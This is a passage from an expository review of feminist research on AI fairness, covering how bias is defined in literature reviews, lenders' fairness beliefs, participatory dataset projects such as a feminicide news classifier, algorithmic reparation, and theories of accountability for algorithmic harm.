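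The 82% figure mentioned earlier comes from *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), in which Sourojit Ghosh and Kyra Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias from ten years of AI research and found that 155 never gave a working definition of it. Many of the 155 did contain a formula, but the reviewers did not accept a purely technical measure as a working definition. A formula specifies exactly what the researcher measured, but the reviewers were also looking for an explanation of why the measured gap is harmful and to whom. A 2020 review of 146 papers on language technology, by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, had already found that researchers used the word "bias" inconsistently.

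A review's findings depend as much on which papers it includes as on how it codes them. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in a dozen databases and conference series, and found 16,464 papers containing the word "bias". Only 63 came from ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and 127 from NeurIPS, one of the largest on machine learning. The reviewers removed whole topics at a time because there were too many papers to read closely and "bias" has several statistical meanings unrelated to discrimination. Ghosh and Wilson could examine every paper in their sample, but their 82% figure comes from the conferences they selected and may not hold for the thousands of papers published elsewhere.

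In 2022, Hannah Devinney, Jenny Björklund and Henrik Björklund surveyed nearly 200 articles on gender bias in language technology. Most articles did not state a theory of gender, even when they clearly defined bias, and almost none used a theory that included non-binary people or considered how gender interacts with other categories. The reviewers often had to infer the theory from the method. For example, a test that replaces "he" with "she" and compares the results implies that there are two genders. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), which covers 304 papers, also reports that most treat gender as binary.

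Researchers' methods don't always reflect their beliefs. Buolamwini and Gebru, for instance, used two gender categories but called this view of gender reductionist. The reviews are therefore better evidence of what the field has measured than of what researchers believe. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) adds that the few papers with a broader view of gender mostly deal with bias against LGBTQ people, and that the field treats them as a separate subject. Research labelled "gender bias" can then keep comparing women with men without considering that work.

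### Engineers and their critics compared

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) surveys 58 works from 2015 to 2021 that were explicitly framed as critiques of computational fairness. Weinberg tagged the works without a second coder and sorted their arguments into nine themes, including how researchers define fairness and classify race, how companies use fairness measures to avoid regulation, and "predatory inclusion", which means bringing marginalised people into a system on terms that harm them. The survey is a good guide to the range of objections, but it cannot show how many scholars share them because it excluded work defending fairness metrics.

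Weinberg also discloses that a programme run by the US National Science Foundation with Amazon paid for the survey, and that the programme's call for proposals presupposed that AI has social benefits. The survey recounts how researchers on educational and employment tests had proposed formal definitions of fairness by the 1970s and found that some were incompatible. Computer scientists later repeated much of this debate, including the complaint that the definitions left out politics.

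In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 works from the human sciences, including fields such as law, sociology and communication. All the engineering reviews connected fairness with how a system distributes its results, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the software. Only seven discussed metrics for intersectional fairness. Of the works from the human sciences, 23 described fairness as a product of history and power, and seven argued that some technologies should not be built.

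Part of this contrast comes from the selection rules. The criteria for the human sciences referred to the social impact of algorithms and to critiques of engineers' proposals. A philosopher who defends calibration, as Hedden does, would fit those criteria poorly. The two sets also contain different kinds of writing, since literature reviews tend to list the same well-known metrics, while most works in the other set develop their own arguments.

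The engineers also acknowledged more difficulties than the main comparison suggests. In their reviews, they most often mentioned that fairness depends on context, and several accepted that statistical methods do not address the root causes of discrimination. The two fields seem to disagree more about what to do about that limitation than about whether it exists.

### What lenders mean by fairness

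Between August 2023 and February 2024, a feminist researcher interviewed 25 executives, data scientists, investors and others connected with companies that lend through smartphone apps in poorer countries. A model uses data the app collects from a customer's phone to decide whether to offer a loan, usually a small one with a high interest rate. Almost everyone insisted that the lending was fair, but only one person described using a metric to check.

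Some interviewees argued that their model could not discriminate because it had no data on customers' gender. Engineers call this approach fairness through unawareness, and it fails when other data reveal gender. Others said an app was fair because anyone with a phone could use it, or because it served people banks ignored. Several equated fairness with accuracy. They reasoned that an accurate model will often give women lower scores if women in a country have less money than men.

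Nobody argued for equal approval rates. One chief executive pointed out that a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it, which makes lending a poor tool for correcting inequality. The researcher acknowledged this danger and proposed other ways for lenders to help, such as flexible repayment schedules, savings tools and access on basic phones.

The company with a metric compared losses with revenue for each group. Suppose women borrow $50 on average and 4% of them default, while men borrow $200 and 10% default. The lender collects a 20% fee from those who repay and spends $5 administering each loan.

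| Average per loan | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Fees collected | $9.60 | $36.00 |
| Lost to defaults | $2.00 | $20.00 |
| Losses as a share of fees | 21% | 56% |
| Profit after administration | $2.60 | $11.00 |

By the company's standard, this lender overcharges women, and cutting their fee to 7.5% would make the two ratios equal. But the lender would then lose $3.40 on every loan to a woman, so it would have a reason to stop lending to women. The metric covers only people who get a loan, so it would not show this. Even at the original fee, a model trained to maximise profit would favour men, although they default more than twice as often.

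Most interviewees said that women repaid more reliably than men and took smaller loans, so the concern is realistic. However, the researcher did not examine any models or loan records, and the interviews cannot show whether these lenders treat women worse. Firmer evidence comes from a Chinese lending platform, where using machine learning to set interest rates led to higher rates for women. The women were no riskier than men but were less likely to turn down an expensive loan.

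### Why developers prefer simple measures

A technology chief at one of the lenders wanted a single number for fairness, partly because asking customers about their experiences would be expensive. Many of the companies were start-ups losing money. A researcher at an organisation that funds such companies said that the companies had promised investors a certain rate of growth and would need more resources to build fairness checks.

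Legal rules provide another reason. Ovalle and colleagues found several papers that took their definition of fairness from antidiscrimination law, such as the American 80% rule of thumb. A company that uses the same definition can cite it to a regulator or a court. Ovalle and colleagues object that satisfying this law is weak evidence of justice, because Crenshaw wrote about courts whose reading of it failed Black women. Even if the law is inadequate, though, a company still has to obey it.

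Formal definitions also suit the way engineers work. Valença and de Souza Santos found that some reviews argue that nobody can trust a system's fairness without a way to verify it, and that engineers can track and test a requirement only if it is concrete.

Even a simple test such as equalized odds requires knowing each person's group, and the reviews describe problems of privacy, consent and security in collecting this information. A lender that does not record gender can truthfully say that its model does not use it, but the lender cannot compare how often it refuses creditworthy women and men.

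Businesses may also have self-interested reasons for preferring numbers. Weinberg cites research by Rodrigo Ochigame on the 1970s, when American civil rights and feminist activists challenged the use of risk classes to set insurance prices. The industry responded by presenting "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter, which shifted the debate from whether to classify people to whether the predictions were accurate. The lenders who equated fairness with accuracy shifted the question in a similar way, although the interviews suggest that most of them sincerely believed the two were the same.

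For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who develop or oversee AI systems. They said they had to justify work on fairness in organisations driven by deadlines, budgets and performance targets, and that good intentions weakened as a project went on. Several wanted binding standards like those in the European Union's AI Act. With a legal duty in place, developers would no longer have to persuade managers that fairness was worth the time.

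University researchers work under similar constraints. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe, most of whom had collaborated on the same EU-funded project. It borrows an idea from Joan Fujimura, a sociologist who observed cancer laboratories and argued that research is "doable" only when the experiment fits both the laboratory's resources and the demands of funders, regulators and others outside it.

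The computer scientists said that outside organisations increasingly wanted socially oriented research but did not make clear what it involved. The scientists also had to write proposals, hire staff, obtain data and produce papers that met their discipline's expectations. They coped by tinkering, or making small local adjustments to keep a project going. In the study's example, an imaginary doctoral student wants to test an explanation method on real users, but the student's supervisor has no time. The student might change the schedule and send video updates. Tinkering can rescue a single study, but the next student will face the same obstacles.

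The preference for simple measures may begin in the classroom. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), Vyoma Raman, Isabel Gallegos and Neha Srivathsa analyse 16 hours of their own recorded discussions about being students and researchers in AI. They recall a data science assignment on predicting insurance risk, in which students had to delete medical records that were far from the average, think about the people they were deleting, and then carry on with the "cleaned" data. An automatic grader marked the work. The three recognised that people like themselves were among those deleted.

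Their account is three critics' recollection of one course in the field they criticize. Some unusual medical records are also typing errors that any analyst should remove. Still, the account is a good example of the modest version of standpoint theory set out earlier. Because of their position, they noticed a problem that a test on the cleaned data could never reveal, and anyone with the original file could check it by counting who was in the deleted rows.

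### Workshops and recommendations

Some feminist researchers have tried to change how developers work as well as describe it. In a paper published in 2022, Goda Klumbytė, Claude Draude and Alex Taylor reported on workshops that brought feminist theory into the design of machine learning systems. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) lists the four concepts they used, which a team designing a loan model might apply as follows:

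- **Situated knowledge:** The team asks whose view of a good borrower the model reflects.
- **Figuration:** The team examines the imagined person behind a category such as "reliable customer", who may turn out to have a salary and no children.
- **Diffraction:** The team reads the bank's records alongside borrowers' own accounts and studies where they differ.
- **Critical fabulation:** The team writes the story of someone the records leave out, such as a woman who never applied because she expected a refusal.

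According to Vethman and colleagues, the workshops showed that building a prototype and writing a story about the people around it can help a team notice who is missing. They also led to a different understanding of accountability, which starts with the question of who is able to respond. Participants therefore worked differently during the workshops, but the paper is about the design process and the tensions between disciplines, and does not compare a finished system with one that a team built in the usual way.

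Vethman and colleagues wanted advice that developers could use at work. They started with 268 papers from FAccT and AIES that mentioned intersectionality, and kept 63 that seemed to go beyond subgroup metrics. When they disagreed about a paper, they included it. They extracted 206 recommendations from these papers and grouped them first into 17 themes and then into five. Unlike Ovalle and colleagues, they did not try to measure agreement between coders, because their method treats each reader's background as a resource. This method suits collecting ideas, but another team might well have arrived at different themes.

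Vethman and colleagues recommend that developers insist on working with other disciplines, write down their positionality, share control with affected communities and pay them for their time, analyse who holds power, and be critical about data and metrics. Their recommendations include a "zero question" about whether AI is suitable for the problem at all. Citing a study of instant loan apps in India, they also recommend letting people complain collectively and anonymously, since a borrower in debt may be too ashamed or exposed to complain alone.

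They then presented drafts to 27 people at a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, managers and a human rights lawyer. Participants discussed the drafts in three groups and answered four open questions, including whether they felt criticised. Many doubted that they had the authority to follow the advice. One said that most projects aimed to do as much as possible with the available data, without anyone asking whether the analysis would give a meaningful answer. Others said that clients trusted numbers more than interviews, and that grants sometimes required an AI system regardless of the problem.

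The second obstacle was fear of getting it wrong. Participants wanted to apply intersectionality perfectly, preferably with a checklist, and some hesitated to start at all. One asked how anybody could check every intersection. Vethman and colleagues reply that developers should start small, for instance by inviting one person from another field or contacting a few civil society organisations. This advice is sensible, but it does not give participants what they asked for, a way to know when they had done enough. A subgroup metric does, which may be a large part of its appeal.

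Vethman and colleagues revised the tone and wording of the recommendations in response to the workshop. The participants thought the advice would help them make the case for community participation to managers and funders. Vethman and colleagues do not report whether anyone later used it this way.

### What small, self-selected samples can show

Interviews with ten people can reveal a common obstacle. If three in ten developers face a particular problem, ten interviews with randomly chosen developers would miss it less than 3% of the time. The interviewees here were not chosen at random, but American lenders, European professors and Dutch research staff complained about deadlines and money to different researchers, so the problem is unlikely to be confined to one workplace.

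Such samples are much worse at showing how common something is. Only one of the 25 people in the lending study described using a fairness metric. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 0.1% to 20%. The researcher invited more than 160 people, and those who declined may have cared less about fairness or had stricter lawyers, so it is hard to tell which way the sample is biased.

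Self-selection can strengthen a conclusion when the direction of the bias is clear. The participants in the Dutch workshop volunteered because they were interested in intersectional fairness. If they found the ideas difficult to apply, less interested colleagues would probably find them at least as difficult. The same reasoning does not work for their praise, because volunteers are more likely than others to like the advice.

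None of these studies of practice measured an effect on a finished system. The audits of face analysis software did, by testing the same products before and after publication. A company with 20 similar projects could run a similar comparison by giving ten randomly chosen teams the workshop and time to act on it, then comparing their products with the other ten teams' products on error rates, complaints and how often staff reversed a wrong decision. It would also have to count each group's abandoned projects, because a team that takes the zero question seriously may decide to build nothing.

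## Projects that build and label with the people affected

Developers who attend a workshop on feminist theory usually still decide for themselves what to build. Some feminist researchers have instead shared that decision with people affected by the problem, such as activists who keep records of murdered women. These people have helped choose the task, label the data and judge the results, and some have doubted that anyone should build an AI system at all.

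### The principles of data feminism

Several of these projects draw on *Data Feminism*, a 2020 book in which Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein set out seven principles for working with data. In 2024 they applied the principles to AI and proposed two more, on the environment and consent. One of their examples is software that scores prospective tenants using eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. The table suggests what a team working on such software would need to do to follow each principle.

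| Principle | What it asks | Applied to tenant screening |
|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Find out who benefits from a system and who bears its costs | Notice that landlords can look up tenants' histories, but tenants can't look up landlords' |
| Challenge power | Use data to change an unjust arrangement | Build a database of landlords' unfair evictions and neglected repairs |
| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question the categories and the ranking they imply | Ask whether people divide neatly into good and bad tenants |
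| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Treat feelings and lived experience as sources of knowledge | Ask evicted people what happened to them |
| Embrace pluralism | Combine many perspectives, giving priority to those most affected | Let tenants help decide what the software is for before anyone builds it |
| Consider context | Find out how the data came about | Check how courts publish eviction records and how racism has shaped housing |
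| Make labour visible | Credit and pay everyone who did the work | Name and pay the people who clean and label the records |
| Environment (proposed) | Count the water and energy a system uses, and ask who suffers the effects | Compare a large model with a simple search tool |
| Consent (proposed) | Obtain people's informed and reversible agreement | Let tenants withdraw their records |

The principles give a team questions to ask, but no test of when an answer is good enough. They can also conflict. Collecting missing data about a neglected group may challenge power, but it may also help the police or an abusive partner to find its members. The people with most to gain from being counted may also be in most danger from it, which Klein and D'Ignazio call the paradox of exposure. They also acknowledge that feminists have criticised consent as too individual and too simple a standard. For example,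 a tenant who agrees to share data about a building also reveals something about the neighbours. Klein and D'Ignazio therefore want collective forms of consent, but have not yet worked out what these would be.

### A classifier for news of feminicide

Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. The word is common in Latin America, where it also draws attention to governments that let the killings continue. Official records are often missing, incomplete or inaccurate, so activists collect their own data, known as counterdata. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* maps more than 180 initiatives around the world that produce data about gender-related violence.

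Most activists who record feminicides rely on the news. They search for stories about killings and copy the details of each case into a spreadsheet or database. They use this data to publish maps and reports, support families and press for new policies. The work is slow and distressing, partly because activists may have to read many articles about the same murder. D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues interviewed activists from ten such projects in six countries for *Feminicide and counterdata production* (2022), and found that they put care, memory and justice at the centre of their work with data.

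As Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, researchers and activists then designed datasets and classifiers together to support this monitoring. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, describe the resulting system, which works in four steps:

1. Each group chooses its keywords, region and news sources, and every day the software collects the stories that match.
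2. A classifier scores each story for relevance and, by default, keeps those that score above 0.75.
3. The software picks out names, ages and dates, and groups stories that seem to describe the same killing.
4. The activists receive an email with links, read the stories and decide which cases to record.

The standard English and Spanish classifiers were each trained on about 400 hand-labelled articles. The team collected and labelled articles in rounds, aiming each round at the model's weaknesses and reconsidering whom the definition of feminicide included. They combined quantitative and qualitative tests with evaluation by the activists, and judged the models by how relevant the results were to each group's work.

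The activists did not want the software to do the whole job. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, they thought no single definition of feminicide would suit every place, and they saw recording a case as a way to honour the woman and keep people from forgetting her. Filling in the database automatically would have saved time but removed part of the reason for doing the work. *Feminicide & machine learning* argues for partial automation, in which software ranks articles by how likely they are to describe a feminicide, to make the research less gruelling.

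By the time Bhargava and colleagues wrote, 26 groups had set up almost 100 searches, which together processed around 100,000 stories a day. Women Count USA used a broad search that matched more than 15,000 stories a day, and the classifier kept roughly 140 of them (0.94%). Mumalá, a group in Argentina, had about 800 matches a day, and the classifier kept about 70 (9%). Both groups said they regularly discovered new cases through the alerts.

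The standard English classifier worked well for groups that monitor all feminicides, but poorly for American groups that monitor killings of Black women, Indigenous women or trans people. One likely reason is that few feminicide stories concern the people these groups monitor. Even if all 140 stories in a day's alerts were about feminicide, only three might concern Indigenous women, and a group that records only those deaths would have to read all 140 to find them. The classifier can't easily narrow the list, because articles often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and often misgender trans victims.

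The team responded with separate datasets and hybrid models. To find cases of women killed by the police, for example, one model searches all articles for police violence. A second model, trained only on articles about police violence, then separates feminicides from other cases. In early evaluations, a much higher share of the stories these models returned were relevant. Bhargava and colleagues do not give scores for each group of victims, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

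A classifier can't find a death that the news did not report. Suppose it catches 90% of relevant articles whoever the victim is, so that it satisfies equal opportunity. If the press covers 95% of killings of white women but only 60% of killings of Indigenous women, the activists will learn of about 86% of the first group and 54% of the second. Bhargava and colleagues found that the software also can't read many Black and Indigenous news outlets, because they publish on Facebook, in PDF files or offline.

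The evidence that the system helps comes mostly from what users told its builders. These users know the subject well and could check each alert against a spreadsheet, so their reports of new cases are credible, but they could not say how many cases the software had missed. They also came to depend on a system they did not run. When one of its main news services had long outages in late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts stopped delivering stories for more than three months.

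### Labelling news in workshops

The same research network later turned from finding news reports to improving them. Journalists often blame the victim or treat a killing as an isolated tragedy, and the researchers wondered whether software could point out such habits. To find out, they needed labelled examples of good and bad reporting. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes how 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries helped produce them.

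The researchers drafted a list of reporting practices from existing guidelines. Good practices included stating plainly that a man killed his wife and giving a helpline number. Bad ones included sensational language and quoting a neighbour who called the killer a good father. Fifty people met online in December 2024, with interpreters for English, Spanish and Portuguese. After short talks about AI and the project, they split into groups of five to ten. Each person read and labelled one to three articles, and the group discussed the results. The meeting ended with a moment of mourning for the victims.

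The participants soon found gaps in the list. One group pointed out six problems in an article that the organisers had labelled in advance as a demonstration. Participants also asked for new categories, such as grammar that hides the killer's responsibility, and wanted to label photographs as well as text.

Other disagreements were harder to settle. Participants from different countries could not agree on whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. Guidelines also conflict over whether to name the victim. Some journalists consider naming her a way to honour her, but Korean media usually withhold the name to protect the family's privacy, and some Aboriginal peoples in Australia have a taboo on naming the dead. Translation caused trouble too. The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and in Spanish this became *crimen pasional*, a phrase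 long used to excuse men who kill women.

The researchers took these disputes to two workshops in 2025 rather than settling them by majority vote. One was in Spanish with about 30 people and the other in English with 14, and participants were grouped by region. The Spanish speakers, who mostly came from Latin America, made good progress. One group explained that a report of "machete blows" carries a stigma in the Caribbean, because it hints at the class of the people involved. The participants then refined the category for reports that present someone as an outsider.

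The English speakers lived as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and most of them spoke English as a second language. They had useful discussions about terms such as "honour killing" and "dowry death", but found it much harder to agree on a common list. Gao and colleagues call this kind of agreement a "tactical consensus", which a group negotiates for a particular purpose and place without claiming that it holds everywhere. They admit that the participants' shared commitment to feminism made it easier to reach. A newspaper editor who had to use the resulting software might not accept the categories.

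After the workshops, 28 people went on labelling articles at home, with a group chat and a weekly video call for support. They labelled 15.5 articles each on average, or about 430 labelled copies in all. The organisers paid $60 for each follow-up workshop and the meeting before it, and $100 to participants who led a group. For the labelling at home, they paid everyone $40 and added $50 to $150 for people who labelled more. Someone who labelled one article therefore received $40, while someone who labelled 60 received at most $190, about $3 an article. They chose this scheme because they did not want to value people only by their output.

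Gao and colleagues show that the discussions changed the categories, an influence paid labellers rarely have. They do not report whether the labels are more accurate or useful than those from an ordinary labelling company. The participants became less certain that they wanted the software. They worried that it would make all stories sound alike or introduce false information, and one hoped that people would learn so much from making the dataset that the AI system would be unnecessary.

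### Asking crowd workers for their reasons

Most people who label data work alone through an online platform and never meet one another. A company then averages their answers or takes a majority vote. Their judgements are part of a language model's positionality, so some datasets record the workers' age, gender and nationality. These records do not show which of those characteristics affected a particular answer.

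Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tested reflexive annotation on 30 workers recruited through the platform Prolific. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short texts, an advertisement for a secretary and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted the passages that influenced them, attached one or more parts of their identity to each passage, and wrote a brief reason. The task took 32 minutes on average. Five of the workers later gave one-hour interviews.

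The written answers included information that a demographic label would have left out. One Black woman objected to the job advertisement as a woman, but to the beauty advertisement as a Black person, because it implied that darker skin was inferior. Another worker tagged a passage with "Gender (Female)", although most of her explanation concerned people who could not afford luxury products, so a dataset containing only her tag would have recorded the wrong reason. She had also rated the job advertisement "very fair" before noticing that its demand for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual applicants.

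Several workers described the limits of what they knew. One white man wrote that he sometimes struggled to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. Arzberger and colleagues connect such remarks to Harding's strong objectivity, because they let others examine the position a worker judges from.

Answering honestly was emotionally hard for some workers. A man of white and Black Caribbean descent found it upsetting to remember his childhood, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable until she learned that the platform would not share her data. Others wrote almost nothing, and one gave only the word "Women" as a reason. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a decision to withhold effort, which is plausible, but a worker in a hurry might have written the same thing.

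The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the questions made people judge more carefully. People wrote about their identities, which is unsurprising because the form asked them to. The researchers did not train a model on the answers, so nobody yet knows whether the extra information would improve one.

A large AI company could easily afford to collect 100,000 judgements this way. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, 32 minutes of work on two texts costs £4.80, so the total would be about £240,000 before the platform's fees. It would be harder to justify asking thousands of strangers on low pay to revisit painful memories for a benefit that no one has demonstrated. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for difficult or high-stakes questions.

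### Algorithmic reparation

Data feminism is concerned with who takes part in a project and on what terms. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) also want to change what a system produces. They accuse fairness researchers of "algorithmic idealism", the mistaken belief that society already rewards merit and engineers need only remove errors and prejudice from their models. Because they think society is deeply unequal, they want algorithms that deliberately direct resources to people whom institutions have held back.

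Davis and colleagues' main example is a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company removed applicants' gender from the data and trained the tool on ten years of employment records from its mostly male workforce. The tool learned to mark down CVs that mentioned a women's college or organisation. Amazon tried to repair the tool, but it kept using new proxies for gender, and the company eventually abandoned it. Davis and colleagues would have made gender a central variable and raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. They would also consider lowering scores that reflect stereotypical signs of white masculinity.

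For the criminal courts, they suggest requiring a higher risk score before a Black defendant counts as high risk, making bail and parole easier to get, and adjusting the statistics for heavy policing. They conclude that if nobody can build such a system for a given purpose, institutions should not use machine learning for that purpose.

These proposals both correct models' mistakes and compensate people for exclusion that happened elsewhere. Suppose a hiring model gives women 60 points when it gives equally able men 70. Adding ten points to the women's scores corrects the mistake, and a defender of ordinary fairness metrics could support it. Adding 15 gives women a five-point advantage as compensation, and only those five points need the moral argument for reparation. The adjustment for heavy policing is a correction, because arrests are a poor measure of crime.

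The law often makes no such distinction. Davis and colleagues list legal bans on collecting or using protected attributes among the obstacles to their plan. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. If a court treated the model's score as an employment test, even the ten-point correction could be illegal, and the employer would have to replace the model. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. European law leaves more room for positive action, but in 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented.

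There is also a moral objection, which is that the burden could fall on people who did no wrong. Reparation usually requires wrongdoers to compensate their victims. Davis and colleagues do not require either group to be identified, because they think oppression works through many institutions at once. They acknowledge that theorists including Young have questioned this use of the idea. In the hiring example, a company that had favoured men for years would lose nothing, but a man applying for his first job would be disadvantaged, and he might be poorer than the woman who got the post.

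Davis and colleagues could reply that no allocation is neutral, and that a system that ignores past exclusion puts the burden of it on other people. That is a good argument for addressing the exclusion, but it doesn't justify any particular number of points. Adjusting for class and disability as well as gender would protect some poor applicants, but someone would then have to decide how many points each disadvantage is worth. Mirsch and colleagues ask designers to avoid ranking oppressions in this way.

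Some reforms would partly achieve the same aim without treating individuals differently by group. Green's proposal to detain fewer people, for example, would benefit Black defendants most wherever the police arrest them more often, and every defendant would still face the same rule. An employer could also recruit at women's colleges and stop using a model that penalises their graduates. These measures are slower and less precise than changing a score but much easier to defend in court.

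### Whether labelling can make amends

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) applies the idea of reparation to the people who produce the data. The researchers spent eight months following the work of Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets for detecting online abuse, and interviewed 12 contributors and staff. One of the researchers also helped Tattle run a project and plan its pay policies, so the study is partly an insider's account.

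Tattle maintains a list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, which platforms could use to moderate posts. It also recruited 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, to help write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing the safety of language models. The group met in six 90-minute online workshops, and Tattle gave them access to counselling. Contributors who disliked shared documents could talk instead, and others turned the discussion into prompts.

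The contributors' knowledge changed the datasets. They pointed out that some sexual slurs also demean sex work as an occupation, and proposed "profession" as a new category. They also argued that the tests should cover sexual violence as a whole rather than "sex-related crimes".

Tattle paid 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian industry rate. It later shared out the leftover budget, which added 932 rupees per workshop. Even if all 23 people had attended every session, their pay would have come to about $4,200, or just over $2 a prompt. Tattle still learned that its bid looked expensive and that it was unlikely to win funding for larger datasets on the same terms. Staff time and counselling add to the cost, but the contributors' pay was small for a test that developers can reuse.

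It was harder to decide who should control the finished dataset. Tattle considered whether to charge platforms for the slur list, share any income with contributors, and let contributors withdraw their work. Most contributors wanted Tattle to decide. Some, such as journalists who had faced physical violence, had more urgent worries. One contributor said that free access for the big platforms would be unfair but worthwhile if it helped women and queer people even slightly. Another pressed for more independent control and questioned the licence terms.

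Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that including people's experiences in a dataset does not by itself make amends to them. A better slur list may prevent some future abuse, but the people it protects still can't make a platform answer for having ignored them. This distinction is useful because companies can easily present a better filter as amends. To make amends, a platform that uses the list would also have to admit the neglect and give those people some power to hold it to account.

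### What participants get to decide

Klein and D'Ignazio cite a warning by Mona Sloane and colleagues that participation is "not a design fix for machine learning". Organisers may invite people only for show, take their knowledge and give little back, or consult them too late to change anything. They may also underestimate the time and money genuine participation takes. Comparing what participants changed with what the organisers kept for themselves is one way to tell whether participants had any influence.

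| Project | What participants influenced | What stayed with the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Feminicide alerts | The purpose of the tool and the limits on automation | Running the servers and keeping the service going |
| News workshops | The categories, the choice of articles and how much work to do | Rates of pay |
| Reflexive annotation | The reasons and identities attached to each label | The texts, the task and any later use of the answers |
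| Tattle's datasets | The categories and the scope of one test | Rates of pay and, in practice, licensing |

By this measure, the feminicide activists had the most influence, because they could reject a central part of the plan. The crowd workers gave the most personal information but had the least influence, because they had no say in what the researchers would do with that information.

More participation is not always better, so Gao and colleagues recommend letting people choose how deeply to get involved. They considered asking their participants how to divide the money, but decided that this would burden them with a question they could hardly influence under the rules of the universities involved. Of the 44 or so people at the two later workshops, 28 chose to continue. People who monitor murders without pay may reasonably prefer having a working tool to attending more meetings about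 it.

Large models make early participation much harder. A group can discuss all of 400 news articles, but not the billions of pages used to train a language model, and few communities can afford the computers to train one. Klein and D'Ignazio see a possible approach in a study by Maria Antoniak and colleagues, who asked pregnant people and healthcare providers about their hopes and fears for a chatbot before anyone built it, and drew from the answers a set of values to guide future work. Communities can also write tests, as Tattle's contributors did. But most such work begins after a company has chosen the training data and the general purpose of the model. Sloane and colleagues warn about this kind of late consultation.

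Representation also becomes harder. The news project's 79 unelected participants came from 35 countries, just over two per country on average. They could explain what a category meant where they lived, but they could not speak for their countries. Participants in the English workshop could not agree on one list of reporting practices, and a company that sells one model worldwide faces the same problem on almost every disputed subject.

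### Exposure and the case for not building

Taking part also creates records, and Arzberger and colleagues warn that someone could identify a worker from them by combining several harmless details. In their sample, only one person identified as Asian. If a company published the answers of such a small group with each worker's ethnicity, anyone who knew that an Asian friend had taken part could find that friend's account of discrimination. Removing the ethnicity would protect the friend but lose some of the context that the method was meant to preserve.

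People who never agreed to take part face the same danger. A database of trans people might show that a clinic neglects them, but a hostile government could also use it to find them. Klein and D'Ignazio therefore want researchers, before they begin, to consider the possible harms with the community and to ask whether a technical project is appropriate at all. Where the danger is serious, a group may be safer if activists publish only totals or collect nothing.

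The case for refusing to build a system is strongest when it would do harm even if it worked perfectly, as Hampton argued about policing. The case is also strong when a simpler measure would meet the need, or when the people affected do not want the system. Participation can hide these reasons, because an invitation to help design a tool implies that it will be built, and a meeting about its categories leaves little time to ask whether anyone needs it. The Dutch developers whose grants required AI had a similar problem.

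Refusing to build or share a tool may also harm the people the refusal is meant to protect. Without the feminicide classifier, activists would have had to search through more articles by hand, and some deaths would have been missing from their records. If Tattle refused to let platforms use its slur list, women who write in Tamil would face more abuse that an English filter does not recognise. People who argue against building a system, like its developers, should therefore compare it with what people would endure without it.

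People can also refuse part of a system. The feminicide activists accepted software that finds articles and rejected software that would record the deaths. They could do this because the researchers had consulted them during the design and needed their cooperation. A crowd worker who objects to a task can usually only give up the task and its pay, and the platform will offer the task to somebody else.

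## Case reports and policy: who answers for harm

Many people contribute to an algorithm's decision, including the engineers who build it, the officials who buy it and the staff who act on its scores. When the decision harms someone, each of them can blame someone else. Lucy Suchman and Iris Marion Young offer feminist accounts of who should answer for the harm. Suchman starts from a designer's particular place in the work, while Young starts from everyone's part in an unjust structure.

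### Located accountability and social connection

Suchman, an anthropologist, spent about two decades at Xerox's research centre in California studying how people work with machines. She drew on Haraway's situated knowledge to criticise "design from nowhere", in which designers hand over a finished product and treat whatever happens next as the users' responsibility. In one of her studies, a lawyer described coding documents for a lawsuit as mindless work that a firm could automate or send abroad. Suchman's team watched the clerks who did it and found that they constantly used judgement, so a designer who had listened only to the lawyer would have built the wrong tool.

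Located accountability requires designers to know where they stand in such a network of people and to answer for their part in it. An engineer working on a credit model should be able to say who asked for it, whose judgement it replaces, which choices were the engineer's own and who will deal with complaints. Suchman thought designers remain responsible for taking part even when they do not control everything that follows.

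Young's social connection model holds many more people responsible than what she called the liability model, in which courts normally look for someone whose wrongful act caused the harm. The liability model suits theft or fraud, but in a structural injustice most people follow accepted rules. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops, where shoppers, retailers, factory owners and governments all help sustain the system. Young argued that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to change it. This is a forward-looking duty to organise with others, and it carries no blame for the past. How much each person should do depends on their power, their privilege, their interest in change and their ability to act collectively.

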